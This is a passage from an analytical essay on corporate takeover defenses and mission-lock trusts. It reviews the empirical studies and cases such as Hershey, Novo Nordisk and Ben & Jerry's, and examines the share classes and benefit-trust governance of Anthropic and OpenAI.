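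Suppose a car maker asks a supplier to spend $5 million on a machine to make parts for its cars. The car maker promises a price that leaves the supplier $1.5 million a year above running costs for five years, or $7.5 million in total. Once the supplier has bought the machine, a new owner of the car maker could push the price down to running costs, because the machine has no other use. If *p* is the probability that this happens straight away, the supplier expects to earn 7.5(1 − *p*) million dollars, so it will buy the machine only if *p* is below one-third. A takeover defense that lowers *p* from 40% to 10% makes the deal possible. A contract could fix the price, but probably not every later decision about volumes, quality and new models.

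The promise is only safe from outsiders, of course. The managers who made it can still break it.

According to Karpoff and Wittry, several studies besides those of staggered boards support the bonding hypothesis. Lenders also charged well-defended companies less for loans, but this is weak evidence that defenses benefit shareholders, because lenders like companies to be cautious even when shareholders would prefer more risk.

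A takeover defense can both entrench managers and reassure suppliers. Share-price studies measure only the net effect, which may be close to zero even if both effects are large.

### Counting a company's defenses

*Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003) scored about 1,500 large American companies on 24 rules. A company got one point for each way in which its rules favoured managers over shareholders. The total is called the G-index, and it averaged nine in 1990.

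Gompers and colleagues compared companies with five points or fewer, among them IBM and Wal-Mart, with companies that had 14 or more, such as Time Warner. A dollar invested in the first group in September 1990 grew to $7.07 by the end of 1999, compared with $3.39 in the second. Adjusted for company size, recent returns and other traits that usually affect performance, the first group's returns were 8.5% a year higher. By 1999, each extra point was also associated with a Tobin's q about 0.11 lower.

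The 8.5% is a fairly rough estimate, since its standard error implies a 95% range from about 2.4% to 14.6%. Comparing each company with others in its industry shrank the gap to 5.6%. Also giving small and large companies equal weight shrank it to 3.6%, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

A gap in returns is also more surprising than a gap in value. If investors know that a company's managers waste a fifth of its profits, they pay a fifth less for the shares and earn a normal return afterwards. A nine-year gap in returns suggests that investors in 1990 misjudged these companies, or that the two groups differed in something other than their defenses.

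Gompers and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap. Defenses might have caused waste that investors underestimated. Managers might have foreseen bad years and adopted defenses to protect their jobs. Or companies with many defenses might have differed in some other way that mattered in the 1990s. The researchers found some evidence of waste, since companies with more defenses spent more on capital projects and acquisitions, but none that managers had foreseen bad years. Other observable traits explained up to a third of the gap. The researchers made no strong claim about cause, because companies had not received their defenses at random.

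Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell showed in 2009 that six of the 24 rules drove these results. The six are staggered boards, poison pills, supermajority votes for mergers, limits on amending the charter, limits on amending the bylaws, and golden parachutes, which are large payments to managers who lose their jobs in a takeover. A company's E-index is the number of these six rules it has.

The return gap then disappeared. In *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010) found no gap for either index between 2000 and 2008. An early draft also reported none in any four-year period that began in 1999 or later. The researchers' explanation is that investors learned to expect better results from companies with few defenses. Until about 2001, those companies beat analysts' profit forecasts more often than companies with many defenses, and after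 that they didn't. More defenses were still associated with a lower Tobin's q and weaker operating results.

This is decent evidence that investors came to expect less of heavily defended companies, but weaker evidence that the defenses were the reason. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that some investors may have noticed which companies did badly without paying attention to their rules.

Both indices also give very different rules equal weight. A company with a staggered board and a poison pill scores two points, and so does one with a golden parachute and a limit on bylaw amendments, although the second would be much easier to buy. In the 2022 study by Karpoff, Schonlau and Wehrly, at most 11 of the 24 rules made a takeover less likely, and only two of those belong to the E-index. Golden parachutes made a takeover more likely, presumably because managers resist less when they will be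 well paid if the bid succeeds.

The more serious problem, which also affects comparisons of staggered boards, is that companies choose their own defenses, and weak companies may want them most.

### Laws that a company did not choose

State takeover laws looked like a way around this problem, because legislatures pass them for every company chartered in the state. Between 1968 and 1982, 38 states passed laws that made hostile bids riskier and more expensive. A 1982 Supreme Court decision effectively invalidated them, and states replaced them with new kinds. By Karpoff and Wittry's count, 33 states make a hostile buyer wait or meet other conditions before merging with its target, 35 endorse poison pills, and 35 let directors consider the interests of people other than shareholders.

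A company can have its charter in one state and its factories in another, so a researcher can compare two factories in the same town when a new law covers only one of their owners. If productivity falls by 1% at the covered company's factory and rises by 1% at the other, the estimated effect of the law is −2%.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2003 paper *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* used this method. After states passed the laws, wages rose at the companies covered. These companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. In this form of entrenchment, protected managers avoid difficult decisions instead of building empires. Karpoff and Wittry list 81 papers that have used state laws in a similar way to study topics including debt, dividends and corporate social responsibility.

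Catan and Kahan argued in 2016 that studies of state antitakeover laws rest on a mistake. Every company already has a shadow pill, meaning its board can adopt a poison pill at any time, and a bidder can't get past a pill without the board's agreement. Most of the state laws also stop applying once the board approves a bid. A bidder who persuades or replaces the board therefore gets past both obstacles, and the pill already blocks any other bidder. If the laws add no protection, they can't have changed wages or anything else, and the correlations in these studies must have another cause.

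Karpoff and Wittry (2013) accept part of this criticism in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*. They argue that a law's effect depends on the state's other laws, the company's existing defenses and what courts had decided at the time. In the version published in 2018, they also accounted for whether a company had lobbied for the law or opted out of it. After these corrections, some earlier results disappeared and others held up.

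They reject the claim that the laws add nothing. Directors who adopt a pill risk their careers. About 7% of large companies lack the kind of unissued shares that a board normally needs to create one. A pill also doesn't always keep a bidder out for long. Twitter's board adopted one against Elon Musk in April 2022 and agreed to sell to him ten days later.

Karpoff and Wittry also say that the many studies linking defenses to company outcomes are hard to square with the idea that most defenses are irrelevant. That argument is circular, because Catan and Kahan dispute those studies. A better reply is that the pill's legal status was unsettled when states began passing the new laws. Both the laws and the pill date from 1982, but Delaware's Supreme Court didn't approve pills until 1985, and an important federal decision on them came only in 1990. For much of that decade a company couldn't be sure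 that its shadow pill would hold up in court, so a state law may well have added protection. The objection that the pill made these laws irrelevant is much stronger for later years.

A new law affects all of a state's companies together, so researchers usually group companies by state when they calculate how uncertain a result is. Delaware's group is enormous and most others are small. Spamann and Hu showed with simulations that this imbalance makes the usual calculation find effects too often where none exist.

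Heath, Ringgenberg, Samadi and Werner object that researchers have tested the same few laws against too many outcomes. If 81 researchers each tested an outcome the laws didn't affect, with a 5% risk of a false positive, about four would report an effect. Karpoff and Wittry reply that this doesn't apply to a test that starts from a theory. But a researcher can usually find a theory after seeing a result, so their reply only partly answers the objection.

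The findings can be unstable, as research on innovation shows. Atanassov (2013) and Karpoff and Wittry (2018) found that companies innovated less after a state antitakeover law covered them, but disagreed about which laws mattered. Keum (2021) found that some of these results depended on the statistical method, and concluded that defenses are associated with more innovation.

### Close votes

In a 2012 paper, Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe studied votes rather than state laws. The votes were on shareholder proposals about how companies are run, including proposals to remove a takeover defense. A company where 70% of votes favour such a proposal probably differs in many ways from one where 30% do, but a company where 50.5% favour it is likely to be much like one where 49.5% do, since a few investors could have tipped either result. If share prices then rise at companies where the proposal narrowly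 passes but not where it narrowly fails, the outcome of the vote is the most likely cause.

One study of close votes found that share prices rose significantly when proposals to remove takeover defenses narrowly passed, which supports the entrenchment hypothesis. Studying close votes also avoids a problem with ordinary event studies. Bizjak and Marquette found that share prices fell when proposals to cancel poison pills were announced, but investors may mainly have learned from the announcement that private talks had failed and an expensive fight was coming. By the day of a close vote, investors already know about the fight and learn only who won.

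In a 2020 study, the same three researchers used close votes on removing defenses to test whether defenses get shareholders a better price. A defense that cuts the yearly chance of a takeover from 4% to 2% makes up for the lost takeovers only if it at least doubles the premium over the market price. Earlier studies had found that pills raise premiums, but Cuñat and colleagues found that a successful vote to remove a defense raised both the chance of a takeover and the premium. They inferred that a less protected company attracts more competing bidders. If so, shareholders don't have to choose between a higher chance of a takeover and a higher premium.

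These are probably the most convincing results against defenses, but they cover a narrow group of companies. A defense reaches a close vote only if somebody dislikes it enough to propose removing it and about half of the votes support the proposal, so companies whose shareholders are content with their defenses don't appear. The 2012 study also found that companies tended to respond to a successful vote to remove a defense by adding a different one, so the vote may have changed a company's total protection less than it seemed to.

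Souther's 2016 study of closed-end funds comes closer to measuring managers' conduct directly. Closed-end funds are investment companies whose shares trade on an exchange, and their assets are easy to value because they are mostly shares in other companies. Funds with more defenses had lower values, higher expenses and better-paid directors.

### Defenses that help young companies and hurt older ones

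Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2022), in *The Life Cycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses*, offer a way to reconcile much of this evidence. They argue that the benefits of defenses shrink and the costs grow as a company ages, but companies rarely remove the defenses they started with. The effect on company value therefore turns from positive to negative, which they call value reversal.

Johnson and colleagues followed 2,283 companies that went public between 1997 and 2011, using the companies' own documents instead of the error-prone standard database. At listing, each additional defense was associated with a Tobin's q 0.283 higher, worth about $23.0 million to the average company. Among companies at least ten years past listing, each additional defense was associated with a q 0.173 lower, a loss of $41.5 million. The association turned from positive to negative about four or five years after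 listing.

A change in the mix of companies could produce the same pattern, for example if buyers acquired the best ones first. So the researchers looked at the 544 companies that survived at least ten years. At listing, those with more defenses had higher values relative to their industry. Four years later the difference was gone, and after ten years it had reversed. The reversal was strongest at companies that never changed their defenses and weaker at those that removed some.

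Johnson and colleagues found that companies left their defenses unchanged in 94.0% of the years observed. They added at least one defense in 4.7% of years and removed one in 1.3%. More than nine in ten companies never removed any of the six defenses in the E-index.

The researchers trace the falling benefits to bonding. Investors put the most value on sales to large customers when a company was young, which is also when suppliers and customers have most reason to worry that a new owner will break the company's promises. To explain the rising costs, the researchers measured how much a company's market value rises when it holds an extra dollar of cash. The increase was about $1.03 in the first five years after listing and $0.75 after ten years. Investors apparently expected managers of older companies to waste a quarter of the money. Managers of young companies usually own a large part of them,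 so waste costs them more.

Shareholders may leave a defense in place after it has become harmful, because organising a campaign against it is expensive and each shareholder receives only a small part of the gain. Companies were more likely to drop a defense if a hedge fund had invested in them or if Harvard's Shareholder Rights Project had targeted them. The hedge funds and the project were willing to do the work for all shareholders.

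The crossover is a poor guide to when any one company should act, because it falls in the middle of a period, from about two to six years after listing, when the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The sample also draws heavily on the technology boom, with 409 companies from 1999 alone. The researchers adjusted for the calendar year, but if the most overpriced companies of that period also had the most defenses, their later decline would look much like value reversal.

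Johnson and colleagues concede that they can't completely rule out that some hidden trait explains the pattern. They tried to by using only the part of a company's defenses that it seemed to have copied from companies nearby or companies that listed around the same time. With this check, the estimated drop per defense after year four was 11.98, about 60 times their ordinary estimate of 0.196. An effect that large isn't believable, which suggests that the check doesn't work well.

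Even so, value reversal explains much of the earlier disagreement. The G-index and E-index studies used databases of large, mostly mature companies and found harm, while studies of newly listed companies tended to find benefits. Later studies of single devices mostly fit this pattern. Staggered boards, like dual-class shares, seem to benefit young companies more than older ones.

The theory explains less about the state laws. Karpoff and Wittry wrote in 2023 that no one had yet studied whether effects on innovation or operating results also change with a company's age. One study of mature companies found that defenses still helped those with important customers. That finding fits the theory only if age stands in for a company's relationships and the size of its managers' stake, as Johnson and colleagues interpret it.

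### What share value leaves out

Most of these studies judge a defense by its effect on shareholders' wealth. That is a reasonable test for a company that exists to make money, but it can give the wrong answer about a safety rule.

Suppose the power producer that wants the 95% limit is a listed company. The looser limit would earn it $7 million a year after its share of the blackout costs. If investors value that income at ten times the yearly amount, the looser limit would add $70 million to the company's market value. An event study would then show a $70 million loss when a defense stopped the producer from changing the rule. The region's loss from the looser limit, valued the same way, is $500 million, but no share price reflects it, so a defense that protected the rule better would score worse.

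Studies of takeover likelihood avoid this problem, but they don't show whether a rule survives, because control of a council can change hands while its rule stays the same. The research on managers' conduct comes closest to what the grid council needs to know. Karpoff and Wittry mention studies of how defenses affect social responsibility, workplace safety and environmental performance, and describe the evidence as mixed. These studies look at what managers do with their freedom, but none of the work the survey describes tests whether a company kept to a stated mission or written rule that its defenses were meant to protect.

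The reasons for value reversal apply to the grid council better than the dollar figures do. Defenses cost young companies little, partly because their managers own large stakes in them. Council members have no such stake, so the council could face the entrenchment problems of a ten-year-old company from its first day.

The members would also find it hard to remove a defense that had gone wrong. Suppose a campaign to remove it would cost $1 million and save the region $10 million, split evenly among the 20 members. Each would gain $500,000, so none would pay for the campaign alone, and no hedge fund would have a reason to run it for them.

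## Trusts and foundations that hold votes for a mission

The defenses described so far protect whoever is on the board. A mission-lock trust instead gives votes or a veto to a separate body whose job is to keep an organisation to a stated purpose. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both have versions of this. Such a trust comes closer than any other takeover defense to what the grid council's members want, but it also creates another group that someone trying to capture the organisation could influence.

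### Four kinds of guardian

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business. Nobody owns the foundation, and its board members can't keep the company's profits for themselves. Steen Thomsen, a Danish economist who has studied these foundations for decades, writes that they typically combine business with philanthropy and put the business first.

The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg and funds science. Members of the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters choose the foundation's board from among themselves. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug maker, the board mostly chooses its own new members. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes, while a small partnership of trustees holds about 93% of the votes and almost no capital.

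The people who benefit from an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who cheats them, but a purpose trust serves a goal, so somebody else has to enforce it. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing, put all the company's voting shares (2% of the total) into such a trust and gave the rest to a nonprofit that works on climate change.

A golden share carries a veto over a list of decisions. The British government kept golden shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s, including Rolls-Royce, largely to prevent foreign control. The buyer of a company can also promise by contract to leave some decisions to an independent board, as Unilever did when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

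| Form | Who appoints the guardians | Who can sue them | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial foundation (Denmark) | Usually the sitting board, sometimes an outside body | Mainly the state authority that supervises foundations, which can also remove board members | The board, with the authority's approval |
| Purpose trust | The founder at first, then whoever has that power under the trust deed | An enforcer whom the founder or a court appoints | Whoever has that power under the deed, or a court |
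| Golden share | The holder, often a government | Hardly anyone, since the holder can usually vote as it likes | The company, with the holder's consent |
| Contractual board (Ben & Jerry's) | The sitting independent directors | The company and its owner | The parties to the contract |

A foundation's purpose can change even when it is well supervised. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own at least 51% of the brewery's capital. In 2007, when Carlsberg wanted to raise money for a large acquisition, the foundation got approval to reduce its stake to as little as 25%, provided it kept a majority of the votes.

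### How foundation-owned companies perform

In theory, these companies should do badly, because no bidder can buy them and nobody on the foundation's board gets richer by watching the managers closely. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) adds that a company may run short of capital if it can't sell shares to the public, but suggests that a patient owner may suit companies that depend on research or expensive equipment.

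Many foundation-owned companies do well. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, find it striking that self-appointing boards have long had complete control of so many successful companies. Thomsen et al. (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. Some of the longer survival follows almost by definition, because a company whose owner won't sell can't disappear in a takeover.

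In a less favorable comparison, Draheim and Franke (2017) matched German foundation-owned companies with family-owned ones and found that the foundation-owned companies financed themselves more cautiously and performed slightly worse. The results look better on social measures. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that among companies in 28 countries, those with foundation owners scored 7.7 to 8.3 points higher on ratings of environmental, social and governance performance.

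None of this shows that foundations make companies better, because the companies that founders give to foundations tend to be successful already. Foundations that own companies, including the Carlsberg Foundation, also fund some of this research.

Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that companies performed better when the foundation's board stood further apart from the running of the company, for instance by having different members from the company's own board. They call this separation "managerial distance". Langlois (2012) reproduced the study's abstract in *Virtual Ownership and Managerial Distance*. A board that also manages the company tends to defend its own decisions, so a separate board is better placed to ask whether they worked. Thomsen (2018) reviews the international evidence in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*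 and concludes that the model can work, but only with good governance, which should not be taken for granted.

### Hershey: an enforcer with his own aims

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave control of his company to a trust that supports a boarding school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust held about 31% of the company's shares and 77% of its votes. The trustees decided to sell, which made financial sense for the school because most of the trust's wealth depended on chocolate. People in the town feared that a buyer would close the factories.

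The pupils and the town were poorly placed to stop the trustees, but in American law a state's attorney general enforces charitable trusts on the public's behalf. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the local court that oversees trusts to block a sale, arguing that it would harm the community. A judge granted a temporary order in early September. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale, turning down $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley.

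A temporary order was enough for Fisher to stop the sale, but it's less clear that this served the trust's mission. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust itself. Fisher protected the town, whose residents could vote for him, although the trust existed for the pupils.

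### Novo Nordisk: a guardian that replaced the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77% of its votes. In 2025 the company's share price fell steeply as its American rival Eli Lilly won over weight-loss drug customers. The foundation thought the board had reacted too slowly and wanted to change much of it at once, while the board preferred to change gradually.

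Novo Nordisk's board and the foundation couldn't agree, and on October 21 the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced that they would leave. The foundation had enough votes to decide the election on its own, and shareholders elected its candidates 24 days later. By contrast, Air Products spent more than a year trying to get past Airgas's staggered board and win control of the company, and failed.

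The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive. This removes much of the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with good performance. If the new board makes a bad decision, the foundation's chair will have to judge his own work. The foundation may still have been right about the old board. But minority shareholders had no way to stop the foundation, and the state authority enforces a foundation's charter without reviewing its business judgement.

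### Ben & Jerry's: a promise with no votes behind it

Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on social issues for years before Unilever bought it in 2000. According to the company's *Verified Complaint* (2022), the merger agreement gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for the social mission. The board could block the chief executive's plans for licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably judged them inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations. It also promised to remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing. One of Unilever's lawyers at the time said that Unilever couldn't "run out the clock".

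The arrangement worked for about two decades. In 2008 Unilever dropped a plan to close the company's first factory after the board objected. But in 2021 the board decided to end sales in the West Bank, and the next year Unilever arranged to continue them through a local distributor. The board sued and the two sides settled. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and later about President Trump. Unilever denied censoring anyone.

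Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Within days, Magnum adopted new rules on who could serve on the Ben & Jerry's board, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). They included a new code of conduct and a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. Amended quorum rules let the board meet without its independent members. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum maintains that the directors became "ineligible" and that its contract allowed its actions, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026).

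The directors say this amounts to removal. A federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed most of their case in August 2026 without settling that point. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order if Unilever broke its promises, but Castel wrote that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). Magnum now owns Ben & Jerry's, so the only company with that right belongs to the company it would have to sue. The directors may still challenge the eligibility rules and sue over missed payments on their own behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

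Magnum has prevailed so far because it rewrote the eligibility rules and because the directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, found with the help of a search firm. ANP's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk* reports that co-founder Ben Cohen says Magnum had no authority to appoint them, which the company denies.

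In September, Magnum alleged in court that the former Ben & Jerry's chair, Anuradha Mittal, had appointed friends over independent candidates and directed about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Mittal's lawyer called this character assassination and part of a campaign against her support for Palestinian rights, according to News India Times (*Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*). A court may reject these claims, but a board that chooses its own successors makes this kind of conduct hard to prevent and gives an owner who wants the board gone an argument for interfering.

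### U.S. Steel: a veto for whatever its holder wants

The Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for about $15 billion in June 2025, after agreeing to give the American government a golden share. The share lets the president veto specified decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad and closing certain plants. The government gave national security as its reason for these powers.

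That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers there. The commerce secretary reportedly told the company that the government would use its veto, and the company dropped the plan. Slabs from one plant matter little to national security, but local voters cared a good deal about the jobs.

The president used the veto within its terms. But the holder changes with elections, and each president can use the veto to protect whatever they care about at the time. A later president could use it to keep a hopeless plant open, or never use it.

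### An outside guardian for the grid council

The grid council could have a trust as its guardian, with five trustees who own no power stations and have no votes on the council. Loosening the 90% limit would require 67 of the 100 member votes and the consent of three trustees. The trustees couldn't propose changes, and members could tighten the limit without their consent.

A guardian with only a veto is much less useful to a captor than one with votes. When the two engineering institutes had ten votes for each ordinary one, capturing them cut the number of other votes the producer needed from 67 to 27. If the producer captures trustees who have only a veto, it still needs 67 votes, as it would without the trust.

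The veto is more useful to someone who wants the limit to stay where it is. Even if better forecasts have made 95% safe, the owner of the power station near the city, which profits from a strict limit, might pay the trustees to refuse. Honest trustees could also be too cautious, since people will blame them for a blackout but never for power that the producer didn't sell. This problem would come up often, because most updates to the world model count as loosening and so would need the trustees' consent.

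The members should therefore limit the grounds for a veto. They could require the trustees to publish a reason that concerns the risk of blackouts, and members could challenge that reason before an outside reviewer. Without a limit, a golden share would let the trustees trade their consent for unrelated concessions, for instance by approving a new weather model only if the council moved its offices.

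The trustees also need to be able to use the veto without a lawsuit. At Ben & Jerry's, the owner could act first and leave the directors to find a court that would hear them. On the grid, software enforces the rule, so the verifier could reject any looser specification that lacked digital signatures from three trustees. Anyone who disagreed with a veto would then have to go to court. Any change to the verifier's own code would need the same signatures.

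### How a captor gets past the guardian

The producer could capture the trust most directly through appointments. If the council appoints the trustees, a producer with five council seats can replace them as their terms end. If the trustees choose their own successors, as most Danish foundation boards do, the producer has more trouble getting its own people appointed. But three captured trustees can appoint friends indefinitely, and the grid council has no state authority to remove them.

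The members could instead let five outside bodies, such as a university, a hospital association and a consumer group, appoint one trustee each. Suppose the producer has an independent 20% chance of capturing each body, and so does the owner of the power station near the city, who wants to block every change.

| Arrangement | Chance that the producer can secure consent | Chance that the station owner can block every change |
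|---|---|---|
| One body appoints all five; three must consent | 20% | 20% |
| Five bodies appoint one each; three must consent | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Five bodies appoint one each; four must consent | 0.7% | 26% |

Spreading the appointments among different bodies helps against both captors. Requiring a fourth consent makes capture much harder for the producer, but it also lets any two trustees block an honest improvement. The figures also overstate the protection if the appointing bodies are linked. For example, a university, a hospital association and a consumer group are close to being a single body if they all depend on one ministry for their budgets.

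A captor can also leave the trustees in place and cut off their money. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years. Unilever then withheld most of a year's funds during the foundation's first audit, and Magnum later threatened to stop paying unless the foundation accepted new conditions. Without engineers to check load forecasts, the grid's trustees would have to trust the producer's figures. If the engineers and lawyers cost $2 million a year, an endowment that pays out 4% a year would have to be $50 million, or an average of $2.5 million per member. That is as much as the region would lose in one year at the 95% limit. An annual budget is cheaper to start, but five council members could cut it just before an important vote.

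Eligibility rules are less conspicuous. Five council members could bar anyone who had worked in the electricity industry in the past ten years. This might disqualify the only three trustees who can read a load forecast, though it would look like a sensible rule against conflicts of interest. Such rules should need the same 67 votes and three consents as a looser limit, and apply only to people appointed later. The trustees could then block a reasonable reform of their own terms, so it would be better to set a single, non-renewable term at the start. If one ten-year term ended every two years, someone trying to capture the trust would need at least four years to get from their first new trustee to their third.

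The trustees may also do nothing. If the council treats silence as consent after 30 days, the producer can get a change approved by delaying appointments until too few trustees remain to object. If silence counts as refusal, an empty trust blocks every improvement, and the council will be under pressure to abolish the trust. Treating silence as refusal is probably safer if a court or regulator fills any seat that stays empty for more than, say, 60 days.

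Trustees can attend without paying attention, though, and those who see only harmless routine updates will get used to signing. To test them, the members could have an independent engineer slip in a proposal with a deliberate flaw once a year, such as a line rating 6% too high, and publish whether the trustees caught it. The verifier would have to know not to load the flawed version if the trustees signed it.

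## Anthropic and OpenAI: takeover defenses around AI developers

Two leading AI developers already have outside guardians of the kind the grid council might appoint. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit foundation. Both guardians work mainly by choosing the people who run the company, and the history of both companies gives some evidence of how far this protects a safety rule.

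### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an initial public offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of shares, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains their rights.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
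|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

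The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) confirms that the two special shares were in place at the listing. The trust's Class T share elects four of the seven directors. The founders' Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined, so the founders can fill the other three seats. The founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair.

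Founders who rely on ten-vote shares can lose control as their company issues more shares. If a founder holds exactly half of the votes this way and the company doubles its number of shares by selling ordinary one-vote shares, the founder's portion of the votes drops to 32%. Class F can't be diluted like this because, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, its voting weight adjusts so that it always holds 50.1% of the votes.

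Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If there is no majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or committing serious misconduct, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

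Class F begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, and it ends 450 days after that. Five of the seven founders would have to go first, and according to the Reuters report, successors also count toward the three. With three members left, two people could apparently direct a majority of the votes in a company worth more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its structure could hinder unwanted mergers, tender offers and attempts to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Like other companies whose founders hold most of the votes, it has little need for a poison pill.

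Anthropic will get a staggered board only after Class F is gone. The directors will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to a second Reuters report, carried by KSL. This adds little while the trust exists, because a buyer could compete only for the three seats the trust doesn't fill, one short of a majority. The staggered board would matter if Class T disappeared as well, because a buyer would then need two annual elections to win four of the seven seats.

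The last layer is Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), that purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This is probably the weakest protection, because directors decide how much each interest counts and Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance. In a company as large as Anthropic, they need shares worth at least $2 million to do so.

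### Who can overrule the trust

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a plan for five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive or set strategy themselves, so they would have to replace their four directors with people willing to do so.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) records three ways Anthropic said the trust could be changed. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees. The article calls this third option "a kind of failsafe" for shareholders and says the required majority grows as Anthropic's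 technology becomes more powerful.

Anthropic did not say how large that majority was, so critics looked for it in the company's charter. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports two alternative requirements. One was a set of separate votes, including half of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The other was 85% of all general voting power, excluding Class T and the non-voting preferred shares.

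But these votes don't seem to be the failsafe. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examines the charter in force just before the listing and finds that turning Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as the shareholders' votes. Nothing in that charter let shareholders overrule the trust. loops concludes that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

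*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also required 75% of the directors to approve any change to the trust's terms, which means six on a board of seven. Any two of the trust's four directors could therefore block a change. The trust also had to get five days' notice before a sale of shares carrying half of the votes. The post's author would have preferred a trigger of 2%, since a buyer can gain considerable influence long before reaching 50%.

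The listing changed who can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can. Employees vote on such special matters through Class E, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Class E expires when Class F does.

The old 85% figure is useful for working out who could block such a vote and who could force one through. According to the prospectus, the founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. The company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies about 13.3 billion shares, so the founders own about 13% of the company. Amazon and Google each hold more than 1.2 billion shares. If all of those are nonvoting Class N shares, the founders own about 16% of the voting shares.

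| What counts towards 85% | Founders' share of the vote | Can the founders block removal alone? | Can outside investors reach 85% without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A and Class F | About 57% | Yes | No |
| Class A only | About 16% | Yes, narrowly | No, they have about 84% |
| Class A and Class N | About 13% | No | Only if about 98% of them agree |

These figures are rough and leave out Class E, which would reduce the outsiders' share further. Under any of these calculations, outside investors have almost no chance of removing the trust against the founders' wishes. If Class F counts, the founders can't remove it alone either. They would need about 28 of the remaining 43 percentage points, which is why the employees matter.

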